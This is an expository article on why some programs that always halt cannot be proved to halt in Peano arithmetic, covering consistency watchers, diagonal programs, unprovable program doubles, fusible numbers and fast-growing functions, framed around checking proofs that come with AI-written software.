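# Halting programs that cannot be proved to halt, and what they mean for verifying AI-written software

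## Halting programs, formal proofs and Peano arithmetic

Formal verification means proving, by the rules of mathematical logic, that a computer program meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do. The proof is written in a fixed logical language, exact enough for another program to check it line by line. AI systems now write both programs and proofs, and a cautious customer might refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, an arrangement called proof-carrying code. This rule would keep out bad programs, but it would also keep out some good ones if there are correct programs for which no proof exists.

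Once the customer has settled which axioms a proof may use, some correct programs cannot be proved correct. Case and Ralston (2016) studied programs that a reader can easily see are correct, but that a theory chosen in advance, however powerful and true, cannot prove correct. These programs need not be obscure, and they can be almost as short and fast as ordinary programs that do the same job. In the simplest cases, the unprovable property is that the program eventually halts.

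### Programs that always finish

A program here is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out one step at a time, starting from an input. We can assume that inputs and outputs are whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because any file is a string of symbols, and we can read a string over an alphabet of k symbols as a number in base k (Oberhoff, 2024, *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*). A run of a program halts if it reaches a last step. Otherwise it continues forever, as happens when a loop waits for a condition that is never met. A program is total if it halts on every input.

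Two statements about a program p look alike and behave very differently:

- The run of p on input x halts: *there is a number of steps t after which the run has ended.*
- The program p is total: *for every input x there is a number of steps t after which the run has ended.*

We can confirm that a particular run halts by starting the program and waiting. If it halts, the record of its steps is a proof. The sentence saying that it halts consists of "there is" followed by something that a bounded calculation can settle. Freund (2023), in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, describes sentences of this form as ones that a computation can verify but not falsify. Even a very weak theory of arithmetic proves every true sentence of this form, so if a particular run halts, there is always a proof that it does, though the proof may be as long as the run.

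Test runs cannot show that a program is total, meaning that it halts on every input, because any finite number of runs leaves infinitely many inputs untried. Only a general proof can cover them all, and which proofs are available depends on the axioms.

### Peano arithmetic and a first termination proof

The usual yardstick is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers. A handful of its axioms, such as x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, fix the behaviour of zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication. The rest of its strength comes from induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes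 that a routine mechanical check can still tell whether a given sentence belongs to the family.

PA has no vocabulary for programs, but it can describe their runs using numbers. The state of a machine at a given moment is a finite text, so it can be encoded as a number, and so can a whole run, which is a list of states. The condition that each state follows from the one before it by the program's instructions then becomes a relation between numbers. Addition and multiplication are enough to express this relation because even PA without induction can represent every computable function, as Oberhoff shows in a condensed proof. "The run of p on x has ended after t steps" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and PA can prove things about it.

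A small example comes from Tony Hoare's 1969 article on program correctness, which Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, reproduce. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

> set r to x and q to 0; while y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q.

With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and the loop stops with q = 3 and remainder 2. Suppose y is at least 1. To show that the loop ends for every x, let P(n) be the property "if r starts at n or less, the loop ends after some number of passes".

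P(0) holds because r is then 0, which is less than y, so the loop ends before its first pass. Suppose that P(n) holds and that r is at most n + 1. If r is less than y, the loop again ends at once. Otherwise, one pass replaces r by r − y, which is at most n because y is at least 1. By P(n), the loop starting from r − y ends after some number of passes, so the loop starting from r ends after one more. Hence P(n + 1) holds, and by induction P(n) holds for every n. Every step can be carried out in PA.

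If the programmer adds a first line that stops the program when y is 0, the program becomes total. It is provably total in PA, which means PA proves that it halts on every input. Logicians also call a function provably total in a theory if the theory proves that at least one program for the function is total. A function can have one program that PA proves total and another that PA cannot prove total.

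The argument works because r shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink for ever. Alan Turing recommended the same method in a 1949 talk on checking programs, where he said the programmer should give the checker a quantity that would "decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". Many termination proofs still work this way. In harder cases, the difficulty lies in finding the quantity and then justifying the claim that it cannot decrease for ever.

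### Right answers, and answers that arrive

Without the extra first line, the division program never halts when y is 0. The test 0 ≤ r always succeeds because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged, so the loop keeps increasing q. Hoare nevertheless proved the program correct without assuming anything about y.

That proof, which takes twelve lines in Apt and Olderog, uses the equation x = r + y·q. The equation is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves the right-hand side unchanged. When the loop ends, the test y ≤ r has just failed, so r is less than y, and q and r are the quotient and the remainder. The proof is correct even though the loop never ends when y = 0. Hoare's notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the program S starts, Q will be true when S finishes, so a program that never finishes satisfies every statement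 of this form.

Hoare proved partial correctness, which means that any answer the program gives is right. Total correctness also requires that the program give an answer. The two properties have different logical forms. If we can compute whether an answer meets the specification, partial correctness can be stated as "for every x and every t, if the run on x has ended after t steps, its answer is right". This statement contains no "there is", and a single run that ends with a wrong answer refutes it. Watching a run cannot refute a claim of totality in the same way, because a run that has gone on for a million steps may end at the next.

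### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof in PA is a finite list of lines. Each line is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, and the last line is the claim. A proof checker reads down the list and rejects the proof if it finds a line that is neither an axiom nor the result of a rule. Oberhoff writes this procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. Kurt Gödel, writing in 1931 before there were computers, needed a chain of 46 definitions over four pages. Checking a proof requires no insight into its subject, and it always finishes, because the list is finite and so is the work on each line.

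Searching for a proof, unlike checking one, may never end. In principle, we can find any proof that exists by going through all possible texts in order of length and checking each. If the claim has no proof, this search runs forever without ever showing whether a proof exists. A mathematician or an AI system can find many proofs far sooner with a cleverer search, but failing to find one still does not show that none exists.

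The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the distinction between decidable and listable sets as vital to the subject. A set is decidable if a mechanical method settles, for every candidate, whether it belongs. It is listable (logicians say recursively enumerable) if a mechanical method generates its members one after another. The theorems of PA are listable, since the search through all texts lists them, but not decidable. If both the members and the non-members of a set can be listed, the set is decidable, because one can run the two lists side by side until the candidate turns up on one of them.

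### The halting problem and Gödel's two theorems

The halting problem is to find a single program that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether that run halts. No such program exists. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out the usual proof, which assumes that such a program exists and uses it as part of another program, q. Given the text of a program p, q checks whether p would halt on its own text. If so, q loops forever, and if not, q halts. When q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

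According to Hamkins and Nenu, Stephen Kleene gave both the halting problem and the argument that it is undecidable in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. They found neither the problem nor the argument in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks commonly credit. Turing's machines were meant to print digits forever, and he asked whether a given machine prints infinitely many. This means that for every n there is a step by which the machine has printed n digits, which has the form of totality rather than halting. Turing's question is strictly harder than the halting problem, because even a program that could consult a perfect halting-decider could not answer it in all cases. The same is true of deciding which programs are total.

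The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to analyze. The division loop, for example, could be analyzed.

If a theory had machine-checkable proofs and correctly proved, for every run, either that it halts or that it does not, a program could solve the halting problem by listing the theory's proofs until one settled the run in question. No program can solve the halting problem, so a theory that has machine-checkable proofs and is never wrong about halting must leave some run undecided. That run never halts, because a run that halts can always be proved to halt.

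The general result is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which was proved earlier and by another route. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version states that for every consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic, some sentence can be neither proved nor refuted in the theory. The proof shows how to construct such a sentence mechanically from a description of the theory. Provability is always relative to a theory, and a sentence that cannot be proved in one theory can be proved in another, if only because it can be added as an axiom, though there may or may not be good reason to accept that axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the common misreading that the theorem shows there are truths nobody can ever prove.

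The second theorem concerns a particular sentence, PA's consistency statement. Because proofs can be coded as numbers, arithmetic can express this statement as "no number is the code of a proof in PA of the sentence 0 ≠ 0". If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. Likewise, no stronger consistent theory with checkable proofs can prove its own consistency statement. The lecture chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes that such a proof would provide little assurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The more serious limitation is that a weaker theory cannot prove the consistency of a stronger one either.

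The theorem can also be stated in terms of programs. A program can check every proof in PA in turn and halt if it finds one of 0 ≠ 0. If PA is consistent, this program runs for ever, but PA cannot prove that it does.

### What a theory must get right

A customer who accepts a proof is relying on the theory behind it, and theories can be reliable in stronger or weaker senses. A theory is *sound* if all its theorems about whole numbers are true. It is *halting-sound* if it never proves that a run halts when the run actually goes on forever; logicians call this Sigma-1-soundness or 1-consistency. It is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. Soundness implies halting-soundness, which in turn implies consistency because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that endless runs halt.

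A consistent theory can still prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever. One example is PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent if PA is. If the axiom led to a contradiction, PA could refute it and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Yet the new theory proves that a program searching for a PA proof of 0 ≠ 0 halts. A checker for this theory would accept that proof and certify the program as halting, although it never stops.

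A theory's consistency is enough to guarantee that some of the sentences it proves are true. For example, if a consistent theory proves that a run never halts, then the run never halts. If it did halt, the record of the run would yield a proof that it halts, and the theory would contradict itself. Freund proves more generally that a theory with basic arithmetic is consistent exactly when all the purely "for every" sentences it proves are true. Partial correctness, under the condition given earlier, is a sentence of that kind, so a customer needs to trust only that the theory is consistent to accept a proof of it.

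Totality is a stronger claim than halting on a single input, but halting-soundness is enough to make proofs of it reliable. From "for every input x the run halts", the theory can derive that the run halts on 0, on 1, on 2 and on each further input separately. If the theory is halting-sound, each of these statements is true, so the program is total. This holds even if the theory is wrong about more complicated sentences. PA is sound by ordinary mathematical standards, since its axioms are true of the whole numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths. Any program that PA proves total therefore halts on every input.

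## How to write a halting program that Peano arithmetic cannot prove halts

Some programs halt on every input even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they do, and such a program can be just a few lines long.

### The consistency watcher

The consistency watcher searches for a contradiction in PA and hangs if it finds one.

```
on input n:
    for k = 0, 1, ..., n:
        if k is the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1, loop forever
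    return 0
```

PA refutes 0 = 1, so a PA proof of 0 = 1 exists only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, no number codes such a proof. On any input n, the watcher then finishes n + 1 checks and returns 0, so it is total. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so some number k codes a proof of 0 = 1. The watcher then loops forever on k and on every larger input. The watcher is therefore total exactly when PA is consistent.

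PA can formalize this argument, because the argument uses only elementary facts about finite calculations. If PA also proved that the watcher is total, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, the watcher halts on every input, but PA cannot prove that it does.

PA can fail to prove that a program halts on every input even when the program runs quickly and computes a simple function. The watcher could be simplified to check only the number n itself, looping if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 and returning 0 otherwise. This version is also total exactly when PA is consistent, and because checking a proof is quick, its running time grows only modestly with the number of digits in n. The watcher computes the constant function 0, as does the one-line program "return 0", which PA easily proves total.

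Whenever a run of a program halts, PA can prove that it halts. So for each input, PA can also prove that the watcher halts on that input, whether it is 0, 1, or 1,000,000.

PA cannot derive the general statement from these theorems, because a proof has finitely many lines and cannot check infinitely many cases one by one. Induction would help only if PA could prove that the watcher halts on n + 1 whenever it halts on n. That would require proving that n + 1 is never the code of a proof of 0 = 1, which is the original problem.

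PA even proves the sentence "for every n, PA proves that the watcher halts on n". If the watcher halts on a given n, the record of the run yields a proof that it does. If it does not halt, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the watcher halts on n. But PA has no general way to get from "PA proves that this run halts" to "this run halts". *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) records the same pattern for a function that grows too fast for PA to prove it total. A fragment of PA with restricted induction proves that, for every input, PA proves that the function has a value.

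A theory can prove every single case of a general statement and still prove the general statement false. The theory from the previous section, which adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, proves that the watcher halts on 0, that it halts on 1, and so on for each number, but it also proves that the watcher loops forever on some input. These theorems do not contradict each other, because the theory never proves of any particular number that the watcher loops on it.

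A programmer can put the watcher's loop in front of any total program p, replacing "return 0" with "run p on n". The new program gives the same answers as p, but if PA proved it total, PA would again prove its own consistency. Every total program therefore has an equivalent program that PA cannot prove total, and deleting the loop from that program gives back p.

### The diagonal program

The diagonal program uses the fact that a machine can list all PA proofs. No program that PA can prove halts on every input computes the same function, so deleting or rewriting parts of the diagonal program cannot make it provably total without changing the function it computes.

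```
on input n:
    go through all texts in order of length, checking each,
        until PA proofs number 0 to n of the form
        "program p is total" have turned up
    let p be the program named in proof number n
    run p on n and return its answer plus 1
```

Suppose that proof 0 is about a program that computes the constant 0, proof 1 is about one that computes n + 5, and proof 2 is about one that computes n². On input 0, the diagonal program runs the first of these, gets 0 and returns 1. On input 1, it runs the second, gets 1 + 5 = 6 and returns 7. On input 2, it runs the third, gets 4 and returns 5. On each input, its output differs from that of the program it runs.

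The program could hang in two places. The search for proof number n always ends, because PA proves at least one program total, and repeating lines in that proof gives infinitely many more. PA is halting-sound, so every program it proves total is total. The run of p on n therefore ends too, and the diagonal program halts on every input.

Suppose some program e computes the same function as the diagonal program, and PA proves e total. That proof has a number in the list, say k. On input k, the diagonal program runs e on k and adds 1, so its answer is one more than e's. But the two programs compute the same function, so their answers must be equal, which is a contradiction. PA therefore cannot prove that the diagonal program, or any other program that computes its function, is total.

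Consistency alone would not guarantee that the diagonal program is total. A program that ignores its input and searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 never halts, but PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that it is total. A diagonal program built on that theory's proofs would eventually run this program and never return. A consistency watcher for the same theory would be total, since the theory is consistent.

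The diagonal program is total exactly when PA is halting-sound. The argument above shows that it is total if PA is halting-sound. For the converse, suppose PA proved that some run halts when it does not. PA would then prove that the program that ignores its input and carries out this run is total, and the diagonal program would hang when it reached that program. Maimon and Matos (2014), in *Versions of Gödel's incompleteness Theorem*, point out that the totality of such a program implies the theory's consistency but does not follow from it, which matters to anyone who wants to add axioms. Cheng (2024), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness*, lists well-known unprovable statements with ordinary mathematical content, and PA proves each of them equivalent to its own halting-soundness.

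The construction also works for theories other than PA. Švejdar's *Arithmetical classification of the set of all provably recursive functions* (1999) assumes only a halting-sound theory with checkable proofs that contains Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory with no induction axioms. It describes a program h with two inputs, a and n. The program finds the first number from a upward that codes a proof that some program is total, runs that program on n and returns its answer. As a varies, h reproduces every function that the theory proves total and no others. The theory cannot prove that h is total, because it could then also prove that the program returning h(n, n) + 1 is total.

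### An unprovable double for every program

The watcher relies on Gödel's second theorem. In *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (2016), Case and Ralston obtained unprovable doubles without that theorem, and their result also covers programs that do not always halt. They fix a theory T that contains PA, has machine-checkable proofs and proves no false sentence of arithmetic. T may be PA or a much stronger theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

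Their first theorem is that every program p has a double q that computes the same function, meaning that it halts on the same inputs with the same answers, but T cannot prove that it does. The length of q is at most a constant times the length of p, and its running time on an input x is at most a constant times the sum of the length of p, the length of x and the time p takes on x. Both constants are small and do not depend on p, so T's inability to prove the equivalence is not due to q being huge or slow.

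The proof gives two candidates for q.

```
candidate A, on input x:
    search for x steps for a proof in T that
        "candidate A and p compute the same function"
    if the search succeeds, return p(x) + 1
    otherwise return p(x)

candidate B, on input x:
    search for x steps for a proof in T that
        "candidate B and p compute the same function"
    if the search succeeds, return 0
    otherwise return p(x)
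```

Each candidate refers to itself, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem permits by letting a programmer write a program as if it had its own text available as data. The search must also take little time. Case and Ralston slow its progress so much that "x steps" of searching take time proportional only to the number of digits in x plus the length of the sentence sought. If a proof exists, the search still finds it for every large enough x.

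Which candidate works depends on how often p halts.

*If p halts on infinitely many inputs*, we choose candidate A. Suppose T proved that A and p compute the same function. T proves no falsehoods of this kind, so they would really compute the same function. But the search would succeed from some input onward, and from there A would return p(x) + 1 wherever p halts. Since p halts on infinitely many inputs, it halts on some input in this range, where A and p would give different answers. This is a contradiction, so T has no such proof. The search therefore never succeeds, so A always returns p(x) and computes the same function as p.

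*p halts on only finitely many inputs.* In this case we choose candidate B. If T proved that B and p compute the same function, B would return 0 on every input from some point onward. B would then halt on infinitely many inputs, unlike p, so the two would not compute the same function. So again T has no such proof, the search never succeeds, and B behaves exactly like p.

Neither candidate works for every p. If p never halts, candidate A never halts whichever branch it takes, and T may easily prove that A and p are equivalent. If p always returns 0, candidate B returns 0 whichever branch it takes, and a short proof shows that B and p are equivalent.

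A reader who follows the argument can see that q and p are equivalent. The double, q, is p with an added test that never succeeds, but T cannot prove that the test never succeeds. Case and Ralston apply this to a program that decides whether a string of symbols is a well-formed formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Such programs and their doubles are short and fast.

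A customer who wants programs that always halt needs only candidate A, because a total program halts on infinitely many inputs. If T proves that p is total, it also proves that A is total, because A's search has a fixed length and both branches then run p once. But T cannot prove that A's answers are right. This unprovable property is partial correctness, so properties other than halting can also be unprovable.

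### Why no algorithm can choose the double

For programs in general, the choice between A and B depends on whether p halts on infinitely many inputs, which no algorithm can decide. A cleverer construction cannot avoid the choice, because Case and Ralston also proved that no algorithm can turn every program p into a single program that T cannot prove equivalent to p.

Suppose that g is an algorithm that turns each program into another. Using the recursion theorem, write the following program, p₀:

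```
on input x:
    apply g to the text of this program, obtaining a program q₀
    run q₀ on x and return its answer
```

By construction, p₀ computes the same function as q₀, which is g's output for p₀. PA can prove this because the calculation of q₀ from p₀ is a single halting run, so PA proves its result, and PA can verify from the text of p₀ that p₀ does whatever the resulting program does. T contains PA, so it proves the equivalence too. Every algorithm g therefore fails on at least one program. For example, if g always chooses candidate A, p₀ runs its own candidate A, which runs p₀, and so on without end. Then p₀ never halts, and candidate A was the wrong choice.

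One exception depends on how the programming language is defined inside T. Case and Ralston define a language in which program number p runs as usual on input x unless a search of x steps finds a proof in T that two different programs of this language compute the same function. In that case, the program returns its own number, p.

If T had such a proof, then from some input onward each program would return a different number, so no two programs would compute the same function and T would have proved a falsehood. T proves no such falsehoods, so the proviso never applies and every program behaves exactly as it does in the ordinary language. Yet under this definition, T cannot prove any two different programs equivalent, even if they differ only by a repeated instruction that has no effect. An algorithm can now produce unprovable doubles simply by making any harmless change to the program. Whether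 a proof about a program exists therefore depends on the formal definition of the machine as well as on the axioms, even when two definitions describe the same behaviour.

### Unprovable programs and unprovable functions

A customer who accepts only PA proofs must reject the consistency watcher, but loses no answers, because the programmer can send "return 0" instead, with a short proof. Likewise, a programmer who wrote one of Case and Ralston's doubles can send the original program, if PA proves what the customer wants to know about it. In both cases the problem is how the program was written, which the programmer can change.

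A customer who rejects the diagonal program cannot replace it with one that PA proves total, because no such program gives the same answers on every input.

The two situations also differ in running time. Suppose PA proves some function f total, and a program e for the diagonal function always finishes within f(n) steps. Then another program could compute f(n), run e for that many steps and return e's answer, or 0 if e has not finished. PA would prove this program total, and it would compute the diagonal function, which no program that PA proves total can do. So for every such f, any program for the diagonal function takes more than f(n) steps on some inputs, whereas the watcher can be fast.

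The diagonal program only needs to return 0 or 1. If it returns 1 when p's answer is 0, and 0 otherwise, it still disagrees with each provably total program on at least one input. Maimon and Matos describe a variant that returns 1 more than the largest value at n of the first n provably total functions, so it eventually outgrows every provably total function. The next section gives natural examples of functions that PA cannot prove total because they grow too fast.

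No algorithm can reliably tell which unprovable programs have provable replacements. Švejdar studied the set of all programs, provable or not, that compute a provably total function. The watcher belongs to this set and the diagonal program does not. To belong, a program must satisfy two conditions:

- For every input, there is a step at which the program halts.
- There is a provably total program that agrees with it on every input.

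The first condition has the form "for every … there is …", and the second has the form "there is … for every …". Švejdar proved that neither form alone can define the set. Any listable set can be defined using only "there is" followed by a condition that a calculation can check, so this set is not listable. A customer can in principle list all the programs that PA proves total by listing the proofs, but no method lists all the programs that an author could replace with a provable one.

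### Why every theory leaves out some total programs

The diagonal argument applies to any algorithm that lists only total programs p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Consider a program that takes an input n, finds pₙ, runs it on n and adds 1 to the result. This program is also total, and its output on each n differs from that of pₙ, so it is not on the list. Therefore, no algorithm can list all the total programs without also listing some that are not total.

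By contrast, the theorems of a theory with checkable proofs are listable. Going through the proofs and picking out the theorems of the form "program p is total" gives a list of programs. If the theory is halting-sound, every program on the list is total, so some total program is missing. If the theory is not halting-sound, the list contains programs that do not always halt, so a customer cannot rely on it.

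By the same reasoning, even the simplest functions have unprovable programs. Given any program p, we can write a second program that runs p on its input n, discards the answer and returns 0. The second program computes the constant function 0 exactly when p is total. If an algorithm could list all the programs that compute the constant 0, we could list the total programs by checking which of these second programs appear. Since no algorithm lists the total programs, none lists the programs for the constant 0. So for any sound theory, there is a program that always returns 0 but that the theory cannot prove does so. The consistency watcher is an explicit example for PA.

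The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) explains that no listable set is harder to decide than the halting problem. A perfect halting-decider could therefore decide membership in every listable set. It could not decide which programs are total, so the set of non-total programs is not listable either.

Knowing exactly which sentences PA proves would not remove this difficulty. The LessWrong post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* compares a device that decides whether PA proves a given sentence with a device that decides whether a given run halts. The first device can also decide halting, because PA proves that a run halts exactly when it does. The second can decide whether a sentence is provable in PA, ZFC or any other theory with checkable proofs, by determining whether a search for a proof halts. The two devices are therefore equally powerful,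 and neither could decide which programs are total.

A stronger theory, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that the watcher is total. But this new theory cannot prove that a watcher for the new theory's proofs is total.

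## Programs that run too long for Peano arithmetic

The diagonal program searches through PA's proofs and has no use except to show a limit of PA. Some programs that have nothing to do with proofs also halt on every input, though PA cannot prove that they do. Unlike the consistency watcher, which is fast, these programs run for so long that no proof in PA can cover all their inputs.

### A one-line program

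Erickson, Nivasch and Xu (2020), in *Fusible numbers and Peano Arithmetic*, study this program, whose input may be a fraction:

```
M(x):
    if x < 0, return -x
    otherwise return M(x - M(x - 1)) / 2
```

We can work out the first values by hand. For M(0), the inner call M(−1) returns 1, so M(0) = M(−1)/2 = 1/2.

For M(1), the inner call M(0) returns 1/2, so M(1) = M(1/2)/2. For M(1/2), the inner call M(−1/2) returns 1/2, so M(1/2) = M(0)/2 = 1/4, and M(1) = 1/8.

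M(2) takes more steps. Each step subtracts M(x − 1) from x and halves the eventual answer. When x − 1 is between 0 and 1, M(x − 1) is the distance from x − 1 to the next number in the list 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on.

| x | M(x − 1) | next x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 15/8 |
| 15/8 | 1/16 | 29/16 |
| 29/16 | 1/16 | 7/4 |
| 7/4 | 1/8 | 13/8 |
| 13/8 | 1/8 | 3/2 |
| 3/2 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 5/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

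After seven halvings we reach M(1) = 1/8, so M(2) = 1/8 ÷ 2⁷ = 1/1024.

M(3) is 1 divided by 2 to the power 1,541,023,937. Erickson and colleagues calculated this exponent from formulas for the values of M, without running the program. The denominator has about 464 million decimal digits, and running M(3) directly would nest calls more than 1.5 billion deep.

M comes from a riddle about fuses that each burn for one hour, but unevenly. If we light the two ends of a fuse at times x and y, less than an hour apart, it burns out at time (x + y + 1)/2. Lighting both ends at time 0 measures half an hour, and lighting the ends of a second fuse at 0 and 1/2 measures 45 minutes. The fusible numbers are all the times we can measure this way, starting from 0. M(x) is the distance from x to the next fusible number in a large subset that Erickson and colleagues call tame. For example, the next tame number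 after 1 is 9/8, which comes from a fuse lit at 1/2 and 3/4, so M(1) = 1/8. We need the restriction to tame numbers because the formula for M misses some fusible numbers a little above 2, as Xu discovered in *Survey on fusible numbers* (2012).

Erickson and colleagues proved that M halts on every whole number and that PA cannot prove this. The input shrinks with every nested call, as in the division program, but it can shrink by smaller and smaller amounts, and a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... decreases forever. The proof that M halts therefore also needs the fact that no infinite sequence of fusible numbers keeps decreasing. If M failed to halt on some x, there would be fusible numbers above x and as close to it as we like, and we could pick an infinite decreasing sequence from them.

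PA can prove that if M failed to halt on x, there would be fusible numbers arbitrarily close above x. So PA cannot prove that every whole number n has a smallest fusible number above it, since that would let it prove that M halts on every n, which it cannot do.

### Counting past the whole numbers

Ordinals extend the whole numbers so that we can number the places in a list that continues after infinitely many entries. The tame fusible numbers, in increasing order, form such a list. It begins with infinitely many entries below 1: 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. These take the places 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the number 1 takes the first place after them all, called ω (omega). The next entry, 9/8, has place ω + 1. Further along, 5/4 has place ω·2, 3/2 has ω², 2 has ω^ω and 3 has ω^(ω^ω).

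The ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-zero) is the first one beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all taller towers of this kind. The list of tame fusible numbers has length ε₀, and Erickson and colleagues proved that the list of all fusible numbers has the same length.

We can write every ordinal below ε₀ as a finite sum of powers of ω, largest first, such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + 3. The exponents have the same form. To compare two ordinals, we compare their largest terms first, much as we compare decimal numbers from the left. We can therefore encode these ordinals as whole numbers and calculate with them in PA.

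A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends. From ω, the first step must go to some whole number, perhaps a million, and after that at most a million steps remain. From ω·2, the first step might go to ω + 1000, which leaves at most a thousand steps before the sequence reaches ω or a whole number. The starting ordinal sets no limit on the number of steps, because the sequence can drop from ω to any whole number.

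For any single ordinal below ε₀, PA can prove that decreasing sequences starting there end, but it cannot prove this for all such ordinals at once. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) explains how this follows from work that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1936 and 1938. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each PA proof and gave a mechanical step that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this step would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. This argument can be formalized in PA, so if PA could also prove that every computable decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends, it would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

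### The fast-growing functions

Ordinals also let us rank functions by how fast they grow. The fast-growing functions start with adding 1, and each later function repeats the one before it:

- F₀(n) = n + 1.
- F_(α+1)(n) is the result of applying F_α to n, n times over.
- If α has no immediate predecessor, as with ω, then F_α(n) = F_(α[n])(n), where α[1], α[2], α[3] and so on is a fixed sequence of ordinals that climbs towards α.

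For ω the sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on, so F_ω(n) = F_n(n). For ω² it is ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on.

Adding 1 to n, n times over, gives F₁(n) = 2n. Doubling n, n times over, gives F₂(n) = n·2ⁿ. Applying F₂ to n, n times over, gives F₃(n), which has no such short formula. F₃(2) = F₂(F₂(2)) = F₂(8) = 8·256 = 2048. For F₃(3), we apply F₂ three times, which takes 3 to 24, then to 402,653,184, and then to a number with more than 121 million digits.

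| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₀(n) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| F₁(n) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| F₂(n) | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| F₃(n) | 2 | 2048 | 3·2^402,653,211 |

F_ω eventually overtakes F₀, F₁, F₂ and every other function with a finite index. It grows about as fast as the Ackermann function, a textbook example of very rapid growth. The series continues with F_(ω+1), which applies F_ω repeatedly, then F_(ω+2), and so on through all the ordinals below ε₀. It ends with F_ε₀, whose value at n is F_α(n), where α is a tower of n omegas. F_ε₀(1) is only 2, but by the rules above F_ε₀(2) = F_(ω+2)(2), which is F_(ω+1) applied to F₈(8).

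### How fast a provably total function can grow

Helmut Schwichtenberg and Stan Wainer independently proved the central theorem around 1970, building on Georg Kreisel's work from 1952. If PA proves that a program is total, then for some ordinal α below ε₀, the program's output on n is less than F_α(n) for every large enough n. PA also proves F_α total for each α below ε₀. It cannot prove F_ε₀ total, because F_ε₀ eventually outgrows every such F_α.

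If F_k always gives an answer, so does F_(k+1), because computing F_(k+1) only requires applying F_k a finite number of times. PA can therefore prove by induction on k that F_k is total for every whole number k, and hence that F_ω is total.

The property in this last induction, "for every n there is a value F_k(n)", is more complicated than a "there is" statement. To get further up the series, PA needs induction for properties with more and more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) states that if we allow induction only for properties with at most n layers, starting with "there is", the resulting theory proves F_α total exactly when α is below a tower of n omegas. With one layer, the theory proves that F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on are total, but it cannot prove this for F_ω.

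Why can PA get no further? Every PA proof is finite, so it uses finitely many induction axioms, and there is a limit to how many layers they have. Suppose that such a proof shows that a program is total. The argument for the bound then rewrites the proof in three stages:

1. Replace each use of induction by the separate steps from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. The result is an infinite proof in the shape of a tree, and an ordinal measures its height.
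2. Remove the lemmas. Wherever the proof establishes a general statement and later applies it, rewrite it to argue directly. Removing one layer of complexity from the lemmas can raise the height from α to about ω^α. There are finitely many layers, so the final height is a tower of limited size, still below ε₀.
3. Read off the answer. A proof without lemmas that the run on n halts after some number of steps must at some point name a number that works. The height of the tree limits how large that number can be, and the limit grows like one of the functions F_α with α below ε₀.

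Schwichtenberg's original proof used infinite proofs of this kind. *Classifying the provably total set functions of KP and KP(P)* (2016), which adapts the method to a theory of sets, calls a later version by Wilfried Buchholz and Wainer considerably more elegant.

Erickson and colleagues showed that 1/M(n) is at least F_ε₀(n − 7) for every n ≥ 8, so 1/M(n) eventually overtakes every F_α with α below ε₀. By the theorem, PA therefore cannot prove that the program that computes M(n) and returns 1/M(n) is total. PA cannot prove M total either, because a proof that M is total would also give a proof that this program is total.

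As Cheng describes, the same method works for many statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a calculation can check the condition. If the smallest y that works for each x grows about as fast as F_ε₀ as x increases, PA cannot prove the statement.

M is the first of a family of programs. In *Generalized fusible numbers and their ordinals*, Bufetov, Nivasch and Pakhomov (2022) nest the recursive call more deeply. Their next program, M₃, returns −x for negative x, and otherwise M₃(x − M₃(x − M₃(x − 1)))/3. They replace the fuses with water tanks that have three taps each, and one tap alone empties a tank in an hour. M₃(0) is 1/3, the time in hours a tank takes to empty with all three taps open from the start. M₃ also halts on every input, but the list of numbers it is based on is much longer than ε₀.

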